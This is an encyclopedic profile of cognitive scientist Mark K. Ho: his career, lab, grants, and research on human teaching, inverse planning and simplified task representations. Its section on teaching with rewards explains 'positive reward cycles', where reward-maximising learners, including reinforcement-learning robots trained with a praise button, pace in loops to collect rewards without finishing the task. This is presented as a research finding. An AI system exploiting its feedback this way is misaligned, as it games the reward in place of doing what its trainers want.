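# Mark K. Ho: career and research on human teaching, planning and goals

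## Mark Ho's career, and the basic ideas his research uses

Mark K. Ho is a computational cognitive scientist and an assistant professor of psychology at New York University (NYU). People in his field write theories of thinking as mathematical models or computer programs and check them against what people do. Ho studies purposeful action, specifically how people plan towards a goal, work out what someone else is trying to do, and teach. On the website of the Computation and Decision-Making Lab, which he leads, he also asks how complex social phenomena arise from individuals' intentions interacting, and how models of human thinking can help engineers whose machines have to deal with people.

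Much of this work uses mathematics from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. That is why Ho, a psychology professor, publishes at machine-learning conferences and in a robotics journal as well as in psychology journals.

### Degrees and posts

Ho studied philosophy before entering the field. He earned his BA in philosophy from Princeton University in 2011, and the philosopher Gil Harman advised his senior thesis. According to his 2023 CV, he graduated magna cum laude, with minors in computer science and in values and public life.

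He then earned three degrees at Brown University: a master's in cognitive science in 2014, a master's in computer science in 2015, and a doctorate in cognitive science in 2018. (The 2014 degree is missing from the older CV but appears in his spring 2026 CV.) Joseph Austerweil chaired his dissertation committee, which also included Fiery Cushman, Michael Littman and Michael Frank. According to the biography on his website, Ho worked with Austerweil and Cushman on teaching and social learning, and with Littman, a computer scientist, on interactive machine learning, in which a person rewards, corrects or instructs a program as it learns. Both lines of work raise the question of what a person means by a reward or a demonstration, which Ho studied in his experiments at Brown. A National Science Foundation graduate fellowship supported him from 2014 to 2019, and Brown gave him a dissertation fellowship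 in 2017.

The years after the doctorate need more care. Between 2018 and 2024 Ho held five posts at four institutions, and short biographies tend to run some of them together. The spring 2026 CV has the fullest sequence:

- 2018 to 2020: postdoctoral researcher, Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences, University of California, Berkeley
- 2020 to 2022: postdoctoral researcher, Department of Computer Science, Princeton University
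- 2022 to 2023: faculty fellow, Center for Data Science, NYU
- 2023 to 2024: assistant professor, Department of Computer Science, Stevens Institute of Technology, in Hoboken, New Jersey
- since 2024: assistant professor, Department of Psychology, NYU

The records differ most over the postdoctoral years. Ho's 2023 CV lists Princeton and Berkeley in a single entry for 2018 to 2022, with Thomas Griffiths as his adviser throughout. Griffiths is a cognitive scientist who models human thought as an efficient use of limited resources. The 2026 CV splits the same four years at 2020. Both versions may be accurate, since Ho was giving talks at Princeton as early as January 2019, in a project meeting led by the neuroscientist Jonathan Cohen, and was still speaking at Berkeley that October. His website biography mentions an affiliation with Berkeley's Learn and Verify Group and describes work with both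 Griffiths and Cohen at Princeton on theories of human problem solving. It also places him in Princeton's psychology and computer science departments, while the 2026 CV lists only computer science.

In June 2022 Ho wrote that he would join NYU's Center for Data Science that September, and according to his biography his fellowship there ended in September 2023. The center's *Faculty Fellow Alumni Outcomes* lists him as a former fellow and Stevens as his next employer. In his Stevens faculty profile, Ho described the Computation and Decision-Making Lab as part of the computer science department there, so the lab is older than his present job at NYU and moved with him. He has also been an affiliate of the Center for Data Science since 2024 and of NYU's computer science department since 2025. He held all three NYU positions as of spring 2026.

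### The lab and its funders

The Computation and Decision-Making Lab, or CoDec, studies what it calls the computational principles behind cognition, decision-making and social interaction, in people and in intelligent machines. In April 2026 it had two postdoctoral researchers, one doctoral student, four graduate collaborators whose main advisers were elsewhere, an undergraduate assistant and a lab manager.

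Their projects cover a wider range of topics than Ho's best-known papers. Sounak Banerjee, a postdoctoral researcher whose doctorate was on team coordination, joined the lab to study how best to teach people to drive. Marianna Zhang, the other postdoctoral researcher, studies how children form beliefs about social groups, and the psychologist Marjorie Rhodes also advises her. The doctoral student, Maya Malaviya, studies how people represent the tasks they want to do. Among the collaborators, Jeroen Olieslagers uses the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and the game four-in-a-row to study planning, and Sev Harootonian examines how people infer what a learner already knows before deciding what to teach. Jing Li, at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, models how beliefs about one's own abilities change and how they might contribute to the risk of mania in bipolar disorder. The advertisement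 *Joint Postdoctoral Position at NYU and Mount Sinai* (2025) invited applications to work with Ho and Shawn Rhoads's laboratory on models of social interaction and their use in psychiatry.

Ho lists five research grants since 2024. Counting only NYU's part of the largest, they come to about $3.17 million.

| Funder | Project or programme | Years | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | Research Initiation Initiative in computer and information science | 2024–2026 | $175,000 |
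| Toyota Research Institute | "Optimal Teaching Strategies for Humans in Hybrid Domains" | 2024–2026 | $420,440 |
| Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | "Predicting Algorithmic Trust at Scale" | 2025–2026 | $1,722,222, of which $887,716 to NYU |
| Toyota Research Institute | "Cognition-Aware Co-adaptation with Humans" | 2026–2029 | $938,419 |
| Office of Naval Research | Young Investigator Award | 2026–2029 | $750,000 |

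The sums come from Ho. Funders and partner institutions have published enough to support the outline, though not every amount. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, a paper from Ho's lab, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) thank the NSF (award 2348442) and Toyota's university research programme. Four of the paper's eight authors work at the Toyota institute. The second Toyota grant begins in the same year as a new five-year phase of that programme. In *Advancing Collaborative Research*, the programme's director, Tsui, describes this phase as 69 projects at 31 universities, including NYU. A university researcher and a Toyota researcher lead each project together.

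DARPA, the research agency of the US military, is paying for a study of when people will let an AI system decide for them. *Joshua Peterson Leads DARPA-Funded Study on AI Trust*, from Boston University, describes a collaboration led by Princeton, with NYU and Cornell as partners. The teams plan to generate thousands of decision problems in areas such as finance, law and medicine, and to measure how far people defer to different AI systems. They hope to build a tool that predicts public trust in a new system before its release. According to Ho's figures, NYU receives slightly more than half of the money.

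The most recent award is from the Office of Naval Research, which announced on 20 February in *2026 Young Investigators* (2026) that 23 academics, out of nearly 330 applicants, would share about $17 million. A typical grant is $750,000 over three years, the same amount and term that Ho gives. Applicants needed a doctorate from 2018 or later, and Ho's is from 2018.

### A drive to the shop: the ideas behind the research

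Nearly all of Ho's published work uses a few basic ideas, which the following example introduces. A woman wants to drive to a shop and can take either of two roads. The high street takes five minutes when it is clear and fifteen when there is a queue, which happens one day in five, when the market is open. The ring road always takes eight minutes.

A **Markov decision process** is a formal description of such a task. Banerjee and colleagues use the standard version, which has five parts, ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states, here where the car is and whether it is in a queue. A is the set of actions, such as turning onto one road or the other. T gives the chances of moving from one state to another after an action. For example, turning into the high street from the junction leads to a clear road with probability 0.8 and to a queue with probability 0.2. "Markov" means that these chances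 depend only on the present state and action, not on how the driver got there. R is the **reward function**, which assigns a number to each action in each state. In this example, the driver loses 1 point for every minute on the road and gains 20 for arriving. γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. On a trip this short, it can be so close to 1 that it makes no difference.

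A **policy**, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "At the junction, always take the ring road" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin there. The value of a policy is the total reward a driver can expect from following it:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,R(s,a) + \gamma\,V^{\pi}(s')\,\right]$$

Here 𝔼 stands for an average, a for the next action and s′ for the state it leads to. The value of being in state s is the reward for the next action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions the policy might choose and the states they might lead to. Because V appears on both sides, a computer can calculate the values by working backwards from the shop to the front door. The high street takes 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7 minutes on average, so its value is 20 − 7 = 13. The value of the ring road is 20 − 8 = 12, so the optimal policy is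 to take the high street.

Another driver on the same roads hates queues, so she loses 2 points instead of 1 for each minute she stands still. On a market day, she would stand still for ten of the fifteen minutes on the high street. She would therefore lose 5 points there on four days out of five and 25 on the fifth, an average of 9, which lowers the high street's value to 11. Her best policy is to take the ring road, because her reward function is different even though the town is the same.

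**Inverse reinforcement learning** runs this calculation backwards. An observer knows the roads, sees what the driver does, and tries to infer her reward function. The method needs an assumption about how rewards produce actions, usually that people act nearly optimally, with a little random error. A common version makes the probability of each action proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. The hurried driver, for whom the ring road is worth one point less than the high street, then takes it about 27% of the time, and the driver who hates queues takes it about 73% of the time. If the observer initially thinks the two drivers equally likely, she should be 73% confident after one trip by the ring road that the driver is the one who hates queues, and 95% confident after three such trips in a row.

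An observer could instead copy the driver's choices without inferring her rewards, which researchers call imitation learning. Banerjee and colleagues point out that copying works well where data are plentiful and new situations resemble the old ones. It works poorly when new situations differ. If the council closes the ring road, a record of the driver's past turns is little help in predicting what she will do next, but an estimate of how much she minds queues is still useful. But inferring rewards is ambiguous, because many reward functions can produce the same behaviour. For example, a driver who just enjoys the view from the ring road would make the same three trips.

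People make inferences like these all the time without doing the arithmetic. A passenger who notices the detour may think "she can't stand traffic", or perhaps "she believes it is market day". Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's beliefs, goals and intentions **theory of mind**. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed in 2009 that it works as inverse planning, in which the observer has a mental model of how a rational person turns goals into actions and uses the rules of probability to reason from the actions back to the goals. Banerjee and colleagues trace the inspiration for this account to inverse reinforcement learning, an engineering method. In a further step that matters for Ho's studies of teaching, a driver who knows that her passenger is learning the way may choose a road partly for what he will infer from her choice.

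So far the example has ignored the effort of planning. The hurried driver could stop at the door and work out whether the market is open. If she always did so, she would take the high street on four days out of five and the ring road on the other, and her average trip would take 5.6 minutes instead of 7. She should stop and think if she minds the effort less than an extra 1.4 minutes of travel. If she minds it more, she should just drive, even though on market days she will sit in a queue she could have avoided by thinking for a moment. Driving without thinking is then still a sensible choice, because the time she would save on average doesn't justify the effort.

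**Resource rationality** is the view that people make the best use they can of limited time, memory and attention. It grew out of a long argument over human irrationality. Expected utility theory holds that a rational person picks the option with the highest value once each outcome is weighted by its probability, but psychologists have spent more than half a century collecting cases in which people do something else. Resource-rational theories try to explain many of those cases together, as the best solutions available to a mind with limits. For example, attention is limited, and Banerjee and colleagues observe that a driver has to give priority to the car ahead or to a child entering a blind spot, and can ignore a pile of leaves in a driveway. Ho's theory of value-guided construal, from his Princeton years, is about how people select what to attend to when they plan.

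A recurring concern about resource-rational models is that researchers can make almost any behaviour look rational if they choose how heavily the model penalises thinking after seeing the data. These models are therefore most useful when researchers set that penalty in advance and the model predicts something that a simpler one would not.

The limits of the driver's mind also make it harder to infer her goals. Suppose she turns into the high street without stopping to think about what day it is, and an observer who knows the market is open sees her. If he assumes that she knows what he knows and plans well, he has to explain why she took a fifteen-minute route instead of an eight-minute one. Unless he puts it down to random error, he will naturally but wrongly conclude that she likes the high street enough to give up seven minutes for it.

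Standard inverse reinforcement learning is open to this mistake. Banerjee and colleagues argue that the assumption of near-optimal behaviour has survived so much evidence against it for a practical reason. It lets engineers use expected utility theory to build algorithms that run on large problems and make predictions about new ones. Until recently, theories of human error offered nothing comparable, because they mostly described particular errors without a general account of when and why people make them. In part of his recent work on AI systems, Ho tries to supply that account in a form engineers can use.

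The mistake matters for **value alignment**, the problem of making an AI system act on the goals and values that people actually hold. A navigation system that made the observer's mistake would infer that the driver likes the high street and send her into the queue every market day. A more powerful route planner would only serve that wrong goal more efficiently. The system needs a correct account of how her goals, knowledge and limited attention together produced the turn she made. Asking her what she wants would help, but the system would still have to interpret her answer. If she says "take the high street", she may mean it as a standing order, or only as advice for days without a market.

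## Brown University: how people teach with rewards and demonstrations

Ho's 2015 master's paper at Brown, *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, describes a four-year-old called Eve who builds castles out of dirt and then treads mud into the living-room carpet. Telling her that mud is bad probably won't be enough, so her parents will also need **evaluative feedback**, meaning praise, reward or punishment given in response to a learner's action. A scolding might change what Eve does because it is unpleasant and she wants to avoid another. She might also take it as a message and infer that her parents want her to keep off the carpet. Ho's doctoral research asked which of these effects people count on when they teach.

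Psychologists have usually assumed that rewards and punishments work by reinforcement, in which learners repeat what brings reward and avoid what brings punishment. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) compare this principle's standing in psychology to gravity's in physics. They accept that rewards and punishments are powerful but question whether ordinary reward learning explains how people use them on one another. For a single action, such as pressing a lever once, the two accounts predict the same feedback. Their predictions differ when a task takes several steps, because a learner who wants rewards may find a way to collect them without ever finishing the task.

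### Positive reward cycles

Suppose, as an invented example, that a woman wants her dog to walk three steps up a path and into the house. The dog gains 2 points, in biscuits, for each step forward and loses 1 point, in scolding, for each step back. If it treats the biscuits as messages, it learns to keep going forward and soon goes indoors. But if it wants as many points as possible, it turns round at the door and paces up and down the path, because a step back and a step forward together gain it 1 point, while going indoors ends the game.

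Whether the dog goes in or keeps pacing depends on how much it values future rewards. When it is one step from the door, going in is worth 2 points, while pacing forever is worth (2γ − 1)/(1 − γ²), where γ is the discount rate. Pacing is therefore worth about 4.2 points when γ is 0.9, and the dog prefers it whenever γ is above roughly 0.82. A time limit doesn't solve the problem. If the game stops after 21 moves, the dog can make nine loops and go in on the last move, earning 15 points instead of 6. The owner could fix the problem by deducting more than 2 points for a step back, or by giving biscuits only at the door.

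Computer scientists call such a loop a positive reward cycle. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) used these cycles to test whether teachers think of feedback as an incentive or as a message. Teachers who think of it as an incentive should avoid creating cycles, or remove them once a learner starts to exploit them, while those who think of it as a message have no reason to do either.

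The researchers defined a learner for each account. The reward-maximising learner adds up expected future feedback and chooses the actions that bring the most. The action-signalling learner tries to work out the target policy π*, the behaviour the teacher wants:

$$P(\pi^{*}\mid h_t)\;\propto\;P(\pi^{*})\prod_{i=0}^{t}P(f_i\mid s_i,a_i,\pi^{*})$$

Here h is the history of the lesson so far, and f is the feedback the teacher gave when the learner took action a in state s. The learner starts with a belief about which policies the teacher might want, P(π*), and then favours the policies that would explain the feedback. In the simplest version, it expects reward for correct actions and punishment for wrong ones. This is also inverse planning, but the learner gets feedback on its own actions, whereas the passenger in the car only watched.

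### The dog-training experiments

Participants recruited online taught a virtual dog to follow a path across a nine-tile grid, from the bottom left to a house at the top right, without entering any of the four garden tiles. In most of the experiments, they could give the dog a mild electric shock, a scolding, nothing, praise or treats, which the researchers scored from −1 to +1. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), a conference paper, had reported early versions of the first two experiments.

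| Experiment | People analysed | Learner | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 39 | 24 dogs, each taking one step | 36 people created at least one positive reward cycle |
| 1b | 80 | The same, with only physical or only verbal feedback | 36 of 40 and 35 of 40 did so |
| 2a | 37 | One dog scripted to improve, then perfect for two days | A six-step loop still earned the dog 0.67 on average |
| 2b | 41 | The same, but perfect for seven days | The loop earned 0.19, not reliably above zero |
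| 3a | 180 | Dogs run by learning algorithms, with one random action in five | People taught the whole task reliably only to action-signalling dogs |
| 3b | 180 | The same, without random actions | Action-signalling dogs again did better |
| 3c | 180 | A four-year-old boy instead of a dog | Action-signalling children again did better |

The result of experiment 1a depends partly on people's own judgments of what a dog would accept, as well as on the scores the researchers gave to shocks and biscuits. Of the 39 people, 32 thought a dog would choose two scoldings followed by three praises over no feedback. The researchers counted a loop that crossed the garden as a cycle only if the person's own answers implied that the dog would gain from it.

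But people did not all teach the same way. Fifteen of the 39 rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, as the communication account predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, and punished steps into the garden. Neither account had predicted this. Ho and his co-authors suggest that these people may have been teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson.

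Experiment 3 is the strongest test, because the learners responded to the feedback. Four of its six algorithms maximised reward and two treated feedback as signals. Participants taught all of them to stay on the path, but the reward-maximising learners often paced there without entering the house. All six algorithms learned the task from a simulated teacher that rewarded only reaching the house by the path and punished stepping into the garden or walking backwards. Real participants did not switch to that strategy, although they had ten game days and expected a bonus for good results. There was no sign that they reduced rewards for correct steps along the way more when a learner was exploiting those rewards.

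These experiments are good evidence of what teachers expect, but weaker evidence of how learners learn. All the learners were virtual, and every experiment used the same small grid. Ho and his co-authors note that real children and dogs are good at maximising rewards, and that brain areas which respond to food or money also respond to praise and signs of a good reputation. They expect people to mix the two strategies in many settings. Praise probably works as a sign of correctness partly because it is pleasant, since few people would use a shock to mean "well done". Experiment 2b is also partly consistent with the reinforcement account, because people's rewards shrank as the dog went on performing perfectly, although its correct steps still earned about 0.43 on the twelfth day.

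*Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) examined how people interpret punishment. Participants expected a harmless punishment that clearly carried a message to be as effective as a harmful one. If punishment worked only as an incentive, removing the harm should have removed most of the effect.

### Training a robot by hand

The cycles matter to engineers because a standard reinforcement-learning program behaves like the reward-maximising dog. If a person trains it with a button for praise, it will search for ways to get more praise, and a better algorithm will find them faster. In the dog experiments, algorithms that were better at maximising reward were generally harder for people to train. Ho and colleagues add that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create positive reward cycles by mistake. A programmer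 can prevent the cycles by making the program maximise only the next reward, but then it can't apply what it has learned to later steps.

An alternative is to change how the program interprets feedback. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues first tested whether people judge an action by itself or compare it with what the learner usually does. They told online participants that a virtual dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at reaching a goal without crossing some green tiles. For two rounds, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the green tiles but was longer than necessary. Participants' feedback on the first step of that route depended on how their dog had behaved before. On a scale from −50 to 50, they gave the step an average of 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it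 had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

MacGlashan and his co-authors model such feedback with the advantage function:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Q is the value of taking action a now and then behaving as usual, and V is the value of behaving as usual from the start. The advantage is therefore how much better the action is than the learner's normal behaviour. Suppose crossing the green tiles is worth 2, the long way round 6 and the shortest safe route 10. Taking the long way has an advantage of +4 for a dog that always crosses the green tiles, but −4 for a dog that always takes the shortest safe route. A trainer who bases feedback on the advantage praises improvement, stops praising a habit once the learner has it, and eventually punishes a partly right action she once praised.

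The experiment fits the general idea better than it fits the formula. A dog that was "alright" and remains "alright" has an advantage of zero, but people gave it the most negative average score, perhaps to punish a lack of progress. The continuing rewards in experiment 2b are also larger than the formula predicts, since an action the dog always takes should earn nothing.

The group's algorithm is called COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It uses feedback to change the learner's policy directly:

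$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta + \alpha f\,\frac{\nabla\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}$$

The numbers θ control the policy, and the learning rate α sets the size of each change. ∇π is the direction in which to adjust θ to make the action more likely. Positive feedback f moves θ in that direction, and negative feedback moves it the opposite way. Dividing by the action's current probability π stops common actions from gaining just because they occur more often. If the trainer's feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change would improve. In this basic form, the program does more of whatever earned praise but never plans ways to earn more, so it would not seek out the pacing dog's trick.

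COACH was tested on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. A trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller to give it feedback of +1, +4 or −1. People usually react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, and the robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so this version of COACH applied feedback to the action from six decisions earlier and, in part, to the actions before that. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a pink ball and backing away from it, each in under two minutes.

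The researchers compared COACH with an earlier method, TAMER, which treats feedback as a sample of how good an action is, regardless of what the learner usually does. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed at two that combined several skills, because it tended to forget. In one demonstration, the researchers used many quick rewards to teach a robot running TAMER to stay still near the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only an orange-topped cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it one small reward. That reward was lower than TAMER's estimate for staying still, so the estimate fell and the robot drove forward. Under COACH, any reward for staying still would have strengthened the behaviour.

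The comparison is useful but small, since one of the co-authors did the training and the team designed the image features by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended the method to deep neural networks, which go through unsupervised training before a person starts giving feedback.

### Showing and doing

Ho also studied teaching by demonstration. In *Showing versus doing* (2016), he and four colleagues examined how performing a task differs from performing it so that someone else can learn from it. With Cushman, Littman and Austerweil, he then wrote *Communication in action* (2021), which Ho describes as a study of the computations behind intentionally communicative actions. The central idea is that a demonstrator chooses actions that reveal her goal to an observer, even when other actions would be better for her.

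A second invented example shows the trade-off. A woman is crossing a park towards one of two benches, one on the left and one on the right, and a friend is trying to guess which. If she walks up the middle and turns at the end, she takes five steps. If she heads towards the left bench at once, she takes six, but she would need nine to reach the right bench that way. A simple formula for her choice is:

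$$U(a) = V_g(a) + w\,P(g\mid a)$$

V is the ordinary value of route a when her goal is g, which here is the negative of the number of steps. P(g | a) is how confident the friend becomes in her true goal after seeing her set off, and w is how many steps his certainty is worth to her. Suppose she wants the left bench and he reasons like the observer in the driving example. The middle route leaves him at 50%, and heading left takes him to about 95%. If w is zero, she is only doing the task and walks up the middle. If w exceeds about 2.2, she heads left because his added confidence is worth more to her than the extra step.

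An observer who assumes that a demonstrator is only trying to save steps will see a small inefficiency in her route, but it makes sense if he knows she is showing him something. Standard inverse reinforcement learning does not account for that explanation.

### When teachers think about the learner's mind

Both kinds of teaching require the teacher to anticipate what the learner will think. In *Planning with Theory of Mind* (2022), Ho, Saxe and Cushman examine how the demands of planning shape theory of mind. Eve's parents could often predict from past experience alone when she would come in muddy. But to choose between a scolding, a demonstration and a mat by the door, none of which they have tried, they need some idea of how her beliefs and wishes lead to her actions.

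Working this out takes effort that teachers may not always make. Harootonian, Griffiths, the neuroscientist Yael Niv and Ho tested when teachers make that effort in *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*. Mentalising means reasoning about what the learner knows, and a heuristic is a simpler rule of thumb. In the experiment, a learner travels down a network of points, collecting the reward at each, but knows only some of the links between them. The teacher sees the whole network and one route the learner took, and can reveal one link.

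Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, give the value of revealing link x to an ideal teacher as:

$$U(x;\zeta) = \sum_{T_L} P(T_L\mid\zeta)\left(V_{T_L\cup\{x\}}(s_0) - V_{T_L}(s_0)\right)$$

The teacher uses the learner's route ζ to judge how likely each set of links T_L is to be the set he knows. She then works out how much more he could earn from the starting point s₀ if he also knew link x. The main shortcut is to add the rewards at the two ends of each link and reveal the link with the highest total. This often works, but it fails badly when the learner's route already includes that link, because telling him about it adds nothing.

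In the first experiment, some people's choices matched mentalising and others' matched a shortcut. Two preregistered experiments then showed that people change strategy depending on the circumstances. Those who practised on networks where the shortcut worked relied on it more and taught worse when it stopped working. Asking teachers to mark three links that the learner might not know improved their teaching, and the benefit lasted after the researchers stopped asking. This suggests that many people who use the shortcut can mentalise but don't always do so unprompted.

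Brain imaging gives some separate evidence that teachers think about learners' minds. In *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners' beliefs*, Vélez, Chen and colleagues scanned 28 people while they chose examples to help learners answer multiple-choice questions. Activity in brain regions associated with thinking about other minds tracked what the learners believed.

In the 2026 paper, Harootonian and colleagues gave the network task to language models including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The ideal-teacher equation described most models' choices better than the shortcuts did. For seven of the models, scores across the 20 networks correlated with people's scores at about 0.76 to 0.89. When given the prompt that had helped people, the models did pick out links that the learner probably didn't know, but their later teaching did not reliably improve and sometimes got worse.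 The researchers conclude that a model can follow a prompt about teaching without teaching better. The equation describes only which links the models chose, so a good fit does not show that the models chose them by reasoning about a learner's mind.

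## Princeton: how people simplify a problem in order to plan

A chess game has far too many possible continuations for a player to work through them all. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, described people as coping with such problems through heuristic search. The player has a complete picture of the board, the pieces and the rules, and she saves effort by looking only a few moves ahead or dropping lines that seem unpromising. Most psychologists who later studied planning also looked at how people limit their search, and treated people's picture of the task as fixed.

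At Princeton, Ho developed the idea that people choose how to represent a problem when they plan. A chess player might think only about the few pieces around her opponent's king and forget the rest of the board until she needs it. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) call this kind of temporary, simplified model a **task construal** in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*. Their theory, **value-guided construal**, holds that people choose the construal that best balances usefulness for action against complexity. It applies resource rationality to the choice of representation, which most theories of planning had left out. *Nature* published the paper in 2022.

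### What a simplification is worth

In the theory, a construal is a set of causes and effects that a person bears in mind. Ho and colleagues give the example of moving around a living room. Pulling the coffee table makes it move, and walking into the couch stops you. Someone who thinks about the table and forgets the couch can make a plan that works perfectly in her head, but when she pulls the table towards her she backs into the couch. The value of a construal therefore depends on how the plan turns out in the real room:

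$$\mathrm{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

VOR stands for "value of representation", and c is the construal. The plan π_c is the best one for a world that contains only the details in c. U(π_c) is the total reward that plan earns in the real task, and |c| is the number of details in c. In Ho's experiments each step takes away 1 point, so including one obstacle in the construal lowers VOR as much as walking one extra step.

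Suppose a maze contains three obstacles and only one of them, a long wall, lies across the direct route. A player who ignores all three heads straight for the wall, has to go around it, and needs 14 steps. If she accounts for the wall from the start, she needs 10.

| What the player bears in mind | Steps | Details | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 0 | −14 |
| Only the long wall | 10 | 1 | −11 |
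| The long wall and one other obstacle | 10 | 2 | −12 |
| All three obstacles | 10 | 3 | −13 |
| Only the two obstacles that don't matter | 14 | 2 | −16 |

The best construal contains only the wall. A complete picture gives an equally short route, but the player loses 2 points for including details that don't affect the route.

Ho and colleagues allow for random error in the choice of construal. They use the same rule as in the driving example but first divide each value by α, so a larger α means more noise. The chance that a person has an obstacle in mind is the sum of the probabilities of all the construals that include it. With α at 1, that chance is about 95% for the long wall and 27% for each of the others. The researchers set α at 0.1, which makes the predictions almost all-or-nothing, and preregistered those predictions. This partly answers the usual worry about resource-rational models,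 because nobody adjusted the penalty for thinking to fit the results.

### The maze experiments

The researchers tested the theory with a task in which people could see everything but still had to decide what to think about. They recruited people online to steer a blue dot across an 11-by-11 grid to a goal. Every maze had a black cross of walls in the middle, and the blue obstacles around it changed each time. In the first study, 161 people solved 12 mazes with seven obstacles each. After each maze, the researchers highlighted the obstacles one at a time and asked, "How aware of the highlighted obstacle were you at any point?" People answered on an eight-point scale, which the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1.

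People reported more awareness of the obstacles that belonged in the best construal. This result alone is weak evidence about planning, because an obstacle near the route is usually both relevant and hard to miss. The researchers therefore designed four "critical" mazes containing obstacles that mattered to the choice of route but lay far from it. They also removed the obstacles from the screen once people started moving, so people had to plan in advance. Half of the participants then took a memory test in which they had to pick which of two obstacles had been in the maze.

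Awareness ratings and memory tests are collected after people finish planning. To follow planning as it happened, Ho and colleagues ran further studies in which each obstacle stayed hidden until the person moved the mouse over it.

| Measure | People | Effect of a rise of one standard deviation in the model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness, first study | 161 | +0.133 on the 0–1 scale, or nearly one point out of eight |
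| Awareness, obstacles removed before moving | 162 | +0.115, or +0.106 when the trial stopped after two steps |
| Recall, critical mazes | 78 | Odds of a correct answer about 1.9 times as high |
| Confidence in recall, critical mazes | 78 | +0.104 |
| Awareness, critical mazes | 78 | +0.175 |
| Mouse-tracking, first mazes | 167 | Odds of inspecting the obstacle about 2.0 times as high; inspection 17% longer |
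| Mouse-tracking, critical mazes | 179 | Odds about 2.2 times as high; inspection 45% longer |

People might also remember an obstacle because it caught their eye or because they had to steer round it. Two control experiments tested these explanations by removing the need to plan. In one, people looked at the same patterns for as long as an earlier participant had studied them, but had to press a key if a red dot appeared. In the other, people collected a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's exact route. Both groups then answered the same questions about the obstacles.

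After the researchers adjusted for the control groups' answers, the theory still predicted the planners' answers. Its coefficient fell only slightly for recall accuracy, from 0.65 to 0.58, but by more than half for confidence (0.104 to 0.039) and awareness (0.175 to 0.054). Much of what people say about their awareness therefore seems to come from looking at the maze and moving through it. The recall test is better evidence that planning itself shapes what people keep in mind.

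Ho and colleagues also compared their theory with ten other predictors. Some came from heuristic search, in which people would notice certain obstacles only as a by-product of imagining moves. Others were simple distances, such as how far an obstacle was from the start or the goal. For this comparison they used a more flexible version of the theory, in which a person can revise her construal as she goes and only the details she adds count as mental effort. They put all the predictors into one statistical model and removed them one at a time. For the critical mazes and the mouse-tracking studies, removing value-guided construal worsened the fit more than removing any other predictor. In the first study, however, an obstacle's distance from the player's route mattered about twice as much as value-guided construal.

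### Getting stuck in a simplification

A good simplification can become a bad one when the task changes. In the 1940s the psychologist Karl Duncker gave people a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and told them to mount the lit candle on a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. Many people never think of this, but accept it at once when they hear it. Psychologists call the error functional fixedness, because people fixate on the box's usual function as a container.

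In *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023) trace this kind of rigidity to the effort of keeping details in mind, which also features in the *Nature* paper, and the effort of switching from one simplification to another. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Ho compares this switching to changing between languages. He also gives the example of a pedestrian who treats a building as one solid obstacle, ignoring its rooms and corridors. This simplification nearly always works because people rarely walk through other people's homes to get to work.

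An invented example shows how the second cost produces rigidity. Suppose a player has learned to treat the blocks in a series of mazes as solid, and then useful gaps start to appear in them. Using a gap saves her 3 steps per maze, worth 1 point each, but thinking about gaps loses her 1 point per maze, and changing her view of the blocks loses her 5 points once. After switching, she gains 2 points per maze, so she should switch if three or more mazes are left. With only one or two left, she does better to keep treating the blocks as solid, although an observer who saw only the last maze would think she had missed something obvious.

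The experiments, with 377 and 294 adults, used mazes of this type. The blocks had notches that were of little use at first but later offered shortcuts. People ignored the notches at first and tended to keep ignoring them when they would have helped. A model with both costs accounted for people's good routes, bad routes and reaction times.

This explains a form of functional fixedness that people acquired a few minutes earlier in the same task. Duncker's participants already had an idea of a box from everyday life and also saw the box full of tacks. A cost of switching may explain their failure too, but the experiments with notched mazes don't test that directly.

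### Splitting a task into subgoals

People can also make a task easier by cutting it into parts. Someone who has never walked from her office to the post office may decide to go first to the café she visits every morning, because she knows the way from there. The detour may add a few minutes, but it makes the route easier to plan. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, developed this idea from an earlier model in *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (2020). They score each leg of a journey, from a place s to a subgoal z, as:

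$$R(s,z) = \mathbb{E}\left[-|\pi| - t\right]$$

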